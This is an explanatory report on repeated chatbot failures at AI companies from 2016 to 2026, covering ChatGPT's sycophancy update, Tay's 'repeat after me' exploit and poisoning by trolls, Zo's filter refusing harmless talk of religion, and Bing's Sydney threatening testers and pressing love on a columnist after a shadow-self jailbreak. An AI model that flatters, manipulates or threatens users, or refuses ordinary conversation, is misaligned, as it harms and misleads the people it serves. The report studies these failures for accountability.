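# Repeated public chatbot failures at the same AI company, 2016 to 2026

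## What counts as a repeat failure and how a chatbot is steered

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Those widely used today run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before release, a company trains the model further and adds other software around it. Since 2016, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI have each had more than one chatbot failure serious enough to make the news. After most of these failures, the company explained what had happened and said what it had learned.

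OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provides two examples a year apart. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their worse impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it promised new tests and stricter release decisions. On 29 April 2026, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explained why successive models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. Although the goblins were mostly harmless fun, unlike the flattery, in both cases the rewards that steer training had changed the chatbot's manner, and OpenAI understood how much only after release. Whether the lesson of 2025 failed or never covered this kind of fault depends on where in the system each fault arose.

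### The layers of control

A company can steer a chatbot at roughly seven places. The earliest is the training data, which gives the model its language and general knowledge, along with any errors, prejudices and gaps in the text. If the text ends before a minister is replaced, the model will keep naming the old minister as the current one, with no sign of doubt. Engineers can filter the text or add to it, but nobody can read it all, and retraining from the beginning is the slowest and most expensive repair.

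The next step is fine-tuning, further training that shapes a model's manner, refusals and preferences. At OpenAI, the model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or earlier models. It then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior. The goblins came from a fault in this step. A signal that rewarded a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit spread to conversations where nobody had selected that personality. It spread partly because OpenAI used model-written answers as examples in later training.

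The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, is much easier to change. Users normally do not see it. An edit takes minutes, needs no training and reaches everyone at once, even if it contains a mistake. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added an instruction to give shorter answers. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the models worse at programming, and the company removed it four days later.

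Many chatbots also search the web or a set of files before they answer and base the answer on what they find, a technique called grounding. If the search returns a satirical article and the chatbot repeats it as fact, the error came from the retrieved document, and the model may have summarised it accurately.

Output filters are separate programs that check a chatbot's text on its way to the user and can block it. Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off mid-answer whenever it reached the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such reports. The fault was outside the language model, in another part of what an Ars Technica article in the same archive (AI Incident Database, 2024) describes as a stack of AI models and content filters. Another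 report in the archive pointed out that someone might also plant a forbidden name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

Limits on use decide who may talk to the chatbot, for how long, with which features, and how many people receive an update at first. Conversation length is the clearest example. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models differ in how far their answers degrade over long conversations, and that several people whose suicides made the news had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. If a company tests its model on short exchanges and then lets conversations run for weeks, its limits on use have a gap, however well the model performs in the tests.

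The last layer is monitoring after release, which includes logs, complaint counts, automated checks and people who can pull an update. When it fails, outsiders notice problems before the company does. The Decoder reported that three separate infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch them right away, but numerous user reports did. Anthropic again had trouble confirming user complaints in the spring of 2026. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems.

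A public failure therefore usually involves the layer where the fault arose and at least one other that let it through. Companies also often repair a fault somewhere other than where it began. OpenAI traced the goblins to fine-tuning, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction about them to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, which covered the fault in that product only. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but those changes could help only models it had yet to train.

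### Repeat failures and the depth of a lesson

In this report, a repeat failure is a public failure that should have been prevented or limited by a lesson the same company announced after an earlier one. The same mistake at two companies is not a repeat, even if the second could have learned from the first. Similar failures at one company do not necessarily count either. Anthropic's two episodes of slow detection look alike, but whether the 2026 one counts depends on what the company committed to change after 2025.

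*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, attributes repeated AI failures to the lack of a collective memory like aviation's. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) adds a second cause, termed failures of imagination, in which developers struggle to foresee a harm when they have not seen one like it. Both explanations fit a company's first failure better than its second, because a company that has published its own account of what went wrong already has a record of it and needs little imagination to foresee a similar failure.

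A company that repeats a failure may not have learned a deep enough lesson from the earlier one. The shallowest lesson is a patch, which fixes only the particular output or exploit that caused the outcry. A process change goes further by adding a test, review step or monitor that also applies to later releases. A new launch rule goes deepest, because it changes who can delay or stop a release and on what evidence.

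OpenAI made or promised changes at every level after the flattery episode. Late on the Sunday after the release, staff edited the system prompt to dampen the behaviour, and on the Monday they began a rollback, which means withdrawing an update and restoring the previous version. Both steps fixed only that release. The company then promised a process change, adding tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests) to its checks before deployment. Finally, it said that faults of personality or reliability could block a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when the measurements looked good. This launch rule addressed a real weakness. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, so it might also have overruled a warning from an additional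 test.

A patch can fix one instance of a failure and leave the wider problem in place. OpenAI fixed the error that the name David Mayer triggered in ChatGPT, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found several other names that still triggered it.

Still, a patch is enough when a fault has one narrow cause, and a patch that works is better than a launch rule that nobody applies. Deeper lessons, such as new internal tests and launch rules, are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can type a name into ChatGPT and see whether it answers, but the public mostly has to take the company's word about a new internal test. A launch rule's effect is clearest when it stops a launch, which outsiders seldom hear about.

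The questions for each failure are what the company promised, whether it kept the promise, and whether keeping it in full would have caught the next failure. The third question distinguishes a broken promise from one that was too narrow. Even the best test for flattery would not have caught the goblin problem. The launch rule could have, if anyone had thought the problem serious enough to delay a launch, but when OpenAI measured it after the GPT-5.1 launch in November 2025, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

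### The case for learning by releasing

The companies answer critics who want fewer releases by arguing that small public failures are the way to avoid large ones later. The best-known version of this argument is OpenAI's, which it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, proposed releasing less powerful systems before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The plan was to learn from a "tight feedback loop", so that as few situations as possible would allow only one attempt.

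OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the fuller argument in March 2025. It argued that if transformative AI arrives in a single jump, people can only practise for that jump, and it makes sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to deserve. OpenAI used this reasoning when it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. If AI arrives as a long series of slightly more useful systems, the company learns from each one how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI restated the claim in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures that its tests had missed. The company had paused access, built tests from those failures and then restored access.

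Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that the statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A list of chatbot embarrassments will not settle that argument about the burden of proof.

The list does bear on a narrower question, which is whether iterative deployment works. It works only if releasing a model exposes faults that testing misses and the company uses what it finds to protect the next release. The flattery update is good evidence for the first condition, and repeat failures test the second. If most lessons stop at a patch, users are supplying warnings that do little for the next release. OpenAI says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so a failure by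 a wholly new mechanism is compatible with honest learning. It is much harder to excuse a failure through a gap that the company had said it would close.

### What incident records leave out

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the press. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They warn that such databases miss incidents the media don't cover and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could also check the securities filings of a company involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of those incidents in their filings.

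Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and tell someone who will report it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definitions. Their example of an incident very likely to get through is an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Most of the failures that shaped these five companies' reputations broadly fit that description. Slow, diffuse harm mostly never reaches the database. This bias distorts comparisons among five large, closely watched companies less than it would distort a comparison with small ones, but the record still over-represents sudden and outrageous failures.

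Press reports also contain little information about causes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reviewed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, covering 4,743 reports, and found only 48 entries with a tagged public response. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, which developers can collect for their own systems. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on the company's own explanation to tell which layer a fault came from. OpenAI's post-mortems are unusually detailed, but OpenAI chose what to include.

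Incident counts can also mislead. TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, partly because of heavier press coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that press attention grew for some themes and shrank for others. The date an entry was added may not show when the incident happened. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, some of which came from working through older reporting, according to Atherton (2026), one of its editors.

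The number of users matters most. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and a fault that occurs at the same rate will produce far more screenshots with more users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, even though their share of the total fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

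The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's own figures to every chatbot on the market, and the simulation gave only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell. A yearly comparison would also miss an event like the April 2025 update, which lasted only days. Still, a product with six times the users can have a second scandal after a real improvement, so the mechanism of a failure is more informative than the number of failures.

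Prevented failures are the hardest to allow for because they usually leave no public record. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) observes that companies are not obliged to publish the problems they find in design and testing, and have little incentive to do so. OpenAI's 2026 account of what it caught in internal use is a voluntary exception. A repeat failure is fairly strong evidence that a lesson did not hold. When a lesson does hold, there is normally nothing to report, but reports would also stop if reporters lost interest, so a year without them is only weak evidence of success.

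## Tay and Zo at Microsoft, 2016 to 2022

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a flippant 19-year-old American, on Twitter. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted tweets denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft apologised on 25 March and explained what it had learned. In December it released a successor called Zo, and by 2022 it had a formal standard for its AI products. Microsoft executives have credited Tay with shaping the company's approach to AI, but the documents only partly support that claim.

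### The precedent in China

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to behave appropriately, because it had already launched a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in May 2014 and a Japanese version, Rinna, in July 2015. On the day of Tay's release, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce was talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo. By December, Microsoft said XiaoIce had more than 40 million users and averaged 23 turns of conversation per session, nearly ten times the industry norm. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft had never seen anything like Tay's collapse with either chatbot.

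XiaoIce's record showed little about how an American audience on Twitter would treat a chatbot. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) relayed a Financial Times report that Tencent, the Chinese social media company, had removed XiaoIce from its chat app in August 2017 because of its political answers. In one answer, XiaoIce said its "China dream" was to go to America.

### How Tay worked and how it failed

Tay came before the large language models behind today's chatbots. Its developers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. They designed it to keep learning from the people it talked to. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," a Microsoft researcher told BuzzFeed News before the release. Users could therefore add to Tay's training data while it was running, and Microsoft had no control over what they added.

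The simplest attack used a game called "repeat after me", in which Tay posted whatever the user dictated, so it did not depend on learning. BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which Tay refused a user's attempt to get an antisemitic remark, then posted the remark after the user started the game. Tay could also draw a circle around a face in a photograph and add a comment, and someone sent it a picture of Hitler. Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan heard that Tay would post almost anything and joined in.

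Users did not dictate everything Tay posted. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that "it was made up". Such answers may have come from what other users had taught it, from its original data or from misinterpreting the question. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* noted at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from hateful users, since users had directly goaded it into many of the worst posts.

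The two faults need different repairs. Microsoft could have removed the game, but to stop users from teaching Tay it would have had to check new material before Tay used it. Pandorabots, which runs a platform for building chatbots, works this way. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, its chief executive said that a human supervisor must approve anything a bot remembers beyond a single conversation, and that organised trolls had tried and failed to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku. Pandorabots stood to gain from the comparison, but the safeguard she described is simple and does not rely on predicting what trolls will try.

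Tay had some filters, which covered vulgarity and similar content, according to Microsoft sources who spoke to BuzzFeed News. It also gave safe, canned answers about a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets (MIT Technology Review, 2016), or about 100 a minute over 16 hours. Staff deleted offensive tweets but could not keep up with the new ones.

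Microsoft quickly changed its explanation. It first described the problem as part of Tay's learning process, in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In a later statement to Digital Trends, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

### Peter Lee's apology

The fullest account is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee, the company's head of research. Lee apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and said Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions before choosing Twitter to reach many more people. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed one specific attack, and he took responsibility for not foreseeing it. He did not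 describe the attack, although reporters had by then published the "repeat after me" exchanges.

The preparations he listed were meant mostly to make Tay pleasant to talk to. User studies can show where a chatbot is dull or confusing, but participants seldom compete to make it say something offensive. A few hostile testers, free to attack Tay however they liked, would probably have found the "repeat after me" problem in an afternoon.

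The most general claim in Lee's post is that AI systems have to improve in public. He argued that nobody can predict every way people will misuse an AI system without learning from mistakes, so developers must work with many people, often in public forums, while taking great care not to offend anyone. OpenAI's later case for iterative deployment rests on the same idea. The argument is reasonable for faults that appear only among very large numbers of users or after months of use, but Tay's most exploited fault was neither kind, which weakens Lee's claim.

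In the post, Lee described work to patch the vulnerability that the attackers had used. He named no process change, such as a new test, review step or monitor, that would apply to Microsoft's next chatbot. The closest he came to a launch rule was a promise to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". He did not say who would judge this or on what evidence, and the promise covered only Tay.

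Five days later, on 30 March, Tay was tweeting again. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described a post about smoking drugs in front of the police, followed by a loop in which Tay talked to itself. Tay sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Business Insider, in *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again*, guessed that this was an automatic reply to users who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself and kept answering. Each message mentioned Tay's own account, so the messages reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had activated Tay inadvertently during testing, and took it down again.

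This was a small repeat failure. Lee had promised that Tay would stay offline until Microsoft was confident in it, but it came back without anyone deciding that it should. The promise covered how managers would make that decision, but Microsoft also needed a technical barrier, such as a separate testing account, to stop a test version from posting to the live account. Tay never officially returned.

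### Zo and the blocked subjects

In December 2016 Microsoft introduced Zo, another social chatbot in the style of a teenage girl, on the messaging app Kik. Microsoft presented it as an English relative of XiaoIce and Rinna, built on the same technology, and did not mention Tay in the announcement. Zo also learned from its conversations, but Microsoft said it had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". BuzzFeed News reported that Zo shared its core technology with Tay, though Microsoft described Zo's version as more evolved. Lee's condition for Tay's return did not formally apply to Zo, even though the two were nearly the same product.

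Microsoft changed two things between Tay and Zo. It released Zo first on Kik, where conversations are private, and added Skype, Facebook Messenger, Twitter and GroupMe later, so an early mistake would have reached fewer people. It also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

In July 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and Zo replied, in the fourth message of their conversation, that the Quran was "very violent". Earlier in the same conversation, according to Neowin, the reporter typed only the name of the American politician Sarah Palin, and Zo replied that it didn't discuss politics. The contrast suggests that Zo's filter looked mainly for particular words in the user's message and did too little to check Zo's reply. The filter also had gaps in checking user messages, since Zo responded to Osama bin Laden's name alone with an opinion on his capture.

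Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such answers were rare, that it had acted to eliminate them, and that it would keep Zo running. It said the problem with them was that they would not encourage people to keep talking to the bot. That is an odd measure of harm for a product aimed at teenagers. Microsoft had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so it could not explain the answers as it had explained Tay's. The reporter had asked an ordinary question, and the remark probably came from Zo's training data, which included public conversations and some private chats.

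The same filter also blocked harmless conversation. Over more than a year, a writer for Quartz tested Zo with pairs of similar messages. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a song played at a bar mitzvah but responded cheerfully to one about going to church on Sunday. For a time it reacted badly to the words Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting. If a user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

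A filter based on a list of forbidden words will block some innocent messages that contain a listed word and allow some offensive answers to messages that don't. Lengthening the list prevents more offensive answers but blocks more innocent messages. A Jewish or Muslim teenager was also much more likely than a Christian one to set off Zo's filter by describing an ordinary day. After Quartz asked for comment in July 2018, Zo became a little less abrupt about some terms and tried to change the subject before leaving the conversation. Microsoft would not explain why "bar mitzvah" was on the list.

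Zo does not count as a repeat of Tay's main failure. Lee's lesson was about organised abuse, and it seems to have held through over 100 million conversations, by Microsoft's count. But the lesson was too narrow to cover a chatbot that offends people without being provoked by trolls, and Microsoft's way of applying it created a new fault. Zo stopped posting on social media on 1 March 2019, and Microsoft withdrew it from one service after another, ending with GroupMe that September.

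### From guidelines to a standard

Microsoft began publishing written advice on chatbots in November 2018, while Zo was still running, with ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI. Cheng (2018), in *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, told developers to make clear that users may be talking to a bot, to admit its limits and to keep it to its job. A bot that takes pizza orders, for example, should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics. Where a bot could affect someone's health, finances or employment, developers should ask whether a person needs to be involved. Cheng, who led Microsoft's work on conversational AI, credited the lessons to a chat program from the 1990s and to more recent work on Zo and Cortana, the company's voice assistant. She did not mention Tay. She described the advice as "just that – guidelines", and developers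 did not have to meet them before a release.

Microsoft's training page for developers, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, recommends starting with broad filters and adjusting them with experience. It also recommends filtering the bot's replies as well as users' messages, and avoiding controversial topics "as entirely as possible". Filtering replies might have caught Zo's remark about the Quran. Microsoft had already tried avoiding controversial topics with Zo, with the results that Quartz recorded. The page also recommends giving users a way to report abuse and warns against leaving moderation entirely to bots.

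The best documentary link to Tay is in Microsoft's security advice. In an undated post on securing machine learning, Microsoft engineers describe Tay as an early example of data poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from, and refer readers to Lee's apology. They advise customers to protect data at every stage and watch for signs of tampering. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* calls poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. It tells engineers to assume that someone has compromised their training data, which is the right assumption for a chatbot that learns from strangers on Twitter. When Microsoft (2019) announced a related research paper, it wrote of protecting AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction". The mention of trolling was probably partly a response to Tay, though the announcement does not name the chatbot.

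Microsoft's rules with the most power over a launch have the weakest documented connection to the chatbot failures. The Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises Microsoft's leadership but has no general power to approve or block products. The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI, such as those that could cause physical or psychological injury. The Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 turned much of this into requirements. Product teams had to assess a system's likely effects on people early in development, get the assessment reviewed, and update it before each new stage of release. They also had to plan for foreseeable failures and monitor the system after release.

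Under the definitions used here, the Standard combines process changes with something close to a launch rule, and it goes far beyond what Lee promised in 2016. It would at least have required a team building Tay to write down how people might abuse a bot that repeats what they dictate, and to show that to a reviewer. This does not show that Tay caused the Standard. Facial recognition, biased speech recognition and synthetic voices had all given Microsoft reasons to write such rules, and these were the examples it cited when it published the Standard.

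The evidence that Tay had a wider influence is mainly what executives said later. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Tay had "had a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI" and had taught the company about accountability. In July 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior security executive, called learning from Tay an important part of widening a team's knowledge. Both were in a position to know, and the security advice partly supports Kelley's remark. But neither remark mentions a rule that exists, or a release that Microsoft delayed, because of Tay. The Standard was less than eight months old when Microsoft added a new chatbot to its Bing search engine. Sydney, the persona that users found there, was the Standard's first prominent test.

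## Bing's Sydney persona and Copilot at Microsoft, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, which the company said summarised search results and let people chat (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had not yet released. Bing searched the web and passed the results to the model, which wrote an answer and cited its sources. A system prompt set the chatbot's rules and gave it the project's code name, Sydney.

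Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of testers, who soon posted screenshots of it insulting them and saying it loved them. The same month, the company explained the behaviour and capped the length of conversations. A user in India had complained about very similar behaviour in November 2022.

### What testers found

The chatbot wrongly told testers that the year was 2022 and, when they corrected it, told them to "change their attitude", according to Fortune (2023). It told one person that they had "not been a good user". An AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023) also mentioned a racist joke and advice on hacking a Facebook account. When AFP asked about a news report that the chatbot had made wild claims, such as that Microsoft spied on employees, the chatbot called the report a smear campaign.

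The wrong year probably came from training text that ended in 2022. Grounding in search results should have corrected it, since almost any news story from that week would have shown the date. The error was trivial, but more search results would not have stopped the chatbot from scolding the people who pointed it out.

Other testers deliberately probed the chatbot's limits, and some extracted and published its system prompt. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that the chatbot had threatened testers for trying to violate its rules. Roose later told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen the screenshots going around. On the evening of 14 February, he talked to the chatbot for two hours.

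For Roose's first 15 messages, the chatbot was cheerful and guarded. It refused to show him its rules and said it liked them. Roose then brought up the shadow self, the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide, and in his 16th message he asked the chatbot to imagine its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, adding that "this is not the real me", and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When he pressed it about extreme acts, it wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear codes. A safety filter then apparently replaced the message with a generic error, but Roose had already read it.

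About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot told Roose that its name was really Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose said he was happily married, it told him he was not, and it kept returning to the subject for much of the next hour. Near the end he asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him sensible advice with links before declaring its love again. The conversation had evidently changed the chatbot's manner without breaking its search function.

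Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that most people would use it for simpler things. This suggests that such conversations would be rare, but it is a weaker excuse for the chatbot's behavior in the second hour, when Roose was trying to change the subject.

### Why long conversations drifted

To write each reply, a language model processes the system prompt, any search results and everything both sides have written so far, and then continues that text. As the conversation grows, the company's instructions make up less of the text and the chatbot's own earlier replies make up more, so after several plaintive messages the most likely continuation is another plaintive message.

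A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company said most people would never see the second problem because it took a lot of prompting.

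Copying the user's tone explains the shadow-self exchange well, since Roose asked for dark confessions and got them. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) similarly compares the conversation to improvised theatre, where actors go along with the scene their partners set up. But tone-copying is a poor explanation for the quarrel about the year, which started when users corrected a fact, and for the declarations of love, which continued after Roose had rejected them.

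Confusion fits those cases better, and one of Microsoft's later fixes targeted it. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, a tagging system helped the model distinguish the user's words, the search results and its own replies. The model receives all of these as one long text, so if it loses track of who wrote what, it may treat its own earlier outburst as something to answer or build on.

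Fine-tuning may also have played a part, since it does much to keep a chatbot's manner steady when a conversation pushes it to change. Accounts conflict on how much of it Microsoft did before the release. The New Yorker described hundreds of human testers whose ratings steered the model towards safer answers, while The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested that the chatbot was released without safety training. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love, but said that in general, the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

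### Five questions at a time

Within days of Roose's column, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and one reply). In a second post under the same title, Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users had to clear the conversation before starting another, so that old text could not confuse the model. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, saying it preferred not to continue the conversation.

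The cap was a crude but good patch. It would have stopped Roose at his fifth message, when he asked to see the rules and the chatbot was still politely refusing. Microsoft could impose it without retraining the model or knowing exactly why it drifted. The cap also restricted people who wanted long conversations for harmless reasons, and they complained on social media.

Microsoft soon began to loosen its chat limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quoted the company's promise to bring longer chats back responsibly, beginning with 6 turns per session and 60 per day. The limits then rose to 8 and 100, 10 and 120, and 15 and 150. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* records part of this sequence. By 31 March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing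 Chat’s session limit* (2023).

A 20-turn session is longer than the 15 questions after which Microsoft had found problems, and long enough to include Roose's request for an unfiltered shadow self. By the end of March, the company was therefore relying on its other fixes, including the tagging system and a choice of creative, balanced or precise answers, which Microsoft had mentioned as a possibility in its first post. Business Today (2023) reported in June that it took several months of work before people could hold extended conversations without unexpected outbursts, and that the chatbot still often gave incorrect answers.

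The Sydney episode is a reasonable example of learning by releasing. Users exposed a fault, and Microsoft contained it within days by imposing limits, which it relaxed while it worked on the cause. However, the company already knew about the fault, which weakens the argument for releasing the chatbot when it did.

### What Microsoft heard before the launch

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. It had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what testers saw in February 2023.

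Ben Schmidt, a designer at the data company Nomic, found the thread after the launch and said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. Willison (2023), a programmer who linked to the thread at the time, later noted that the forum had gone offline and only an archived copy remained.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models". A spokesperson told The Verge that the company began testing in India in late 2020 and that the findings helped shape the new Bing. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses that dated back at least to November.

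That weakens Scott's defence of the launch. He told Roose that such conversations were "impossible to discover in the lab", but a much smaller test had already produced one. A single unverified complaint is weak evidence, and Scott said most people in testing had held short, focused conversations. Still, anyone at Microsoft who read the complaint could have tried to reproduce the behaviour by arguing with the chatbot for a few hours.

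In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against moving too quickly with the unreleased GPT-4, because reducing its inaccurate and strange responses might take time. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* quotes the Journal's wording. OpenAI had some self-interest in giving this advice, since its ChatGPT competed with Bing, but the warning proved largely accurate.

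The most serious allegation is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. Two investigations later found that it had. The board reviewed powerful models before their first release or their use in a new product. Microsoft says that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them, and that they used the review for GPT-4.

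Two accounts describe Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The first is in a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, lists the test among the matters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his directors about before they briefly dismissed him in November 2023. The second is a New Yorker article of April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

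Madhyamam reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but that after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed they had. If so, the company's 2023 description of Sydney as a feature based on earlier models was at best incomplete.

Neither investigation establishes which model Gupta was talking to. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had seen the fault in the model it was about to launch. If it was an older model, the same behavior had appeared in two models, which would suggest a shared cause, such as their instructions or Microsoft's tuning. Either way, Microsoft had reason to test long, argumentative conversations before February.

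Microsoft did assess the product. In a post quoted by Semafor, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the potential harms and build new ways to measure them. The Responsible AI Standard required this work, along with plans for foreseeable failures. After the November complaint, a hostile chatbot was a foreseeable failure.

### Sydney compared with Tay

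Just before the trouble with Sydney became public, Scott had called Tay a catalyst on the podcast Hard Fork and said that Microsoft had had to solve "all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes. Microsoft had solved some of those problems.

| | Tay, 2016 | Sydney, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people met it | Public posts on Twitter | Private chats, limited group of testers |
| Learning from users | Continued while it was running | Cleared at the end of each session |
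| What set it off | Organised trolling, some ordinary questions | Deliberate probing, some ordinary corrections |
| Earlier signs of trouble | None from its sister chatbots, as far as Microsoft said | A complaint from India in November 2022 |
| Microsoft's explanation | One attack it had failed to foresee | Long sessions that confused the model |
| First response | Offline after about 16 hours | Stayed online with capped sessions |

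The most important repair after Tay was that Sydney did not learn live from its users, so one person's conversation did not directly change the next person's. In Gupta's exchange, Sydney had written, "I do not learn or change from your feedback". The reply was rude, but it was apparently accurate about live learning. Web search still gave people a narrower way to influence Sydney, because anything they published about it could come back to it as a search result.

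Private chats and a restricted preview also limited the damage. The public saw Sydney's worst messages as screenshots, some days after they were sent, so Microsoft could keep the service running while it worked on the problem.

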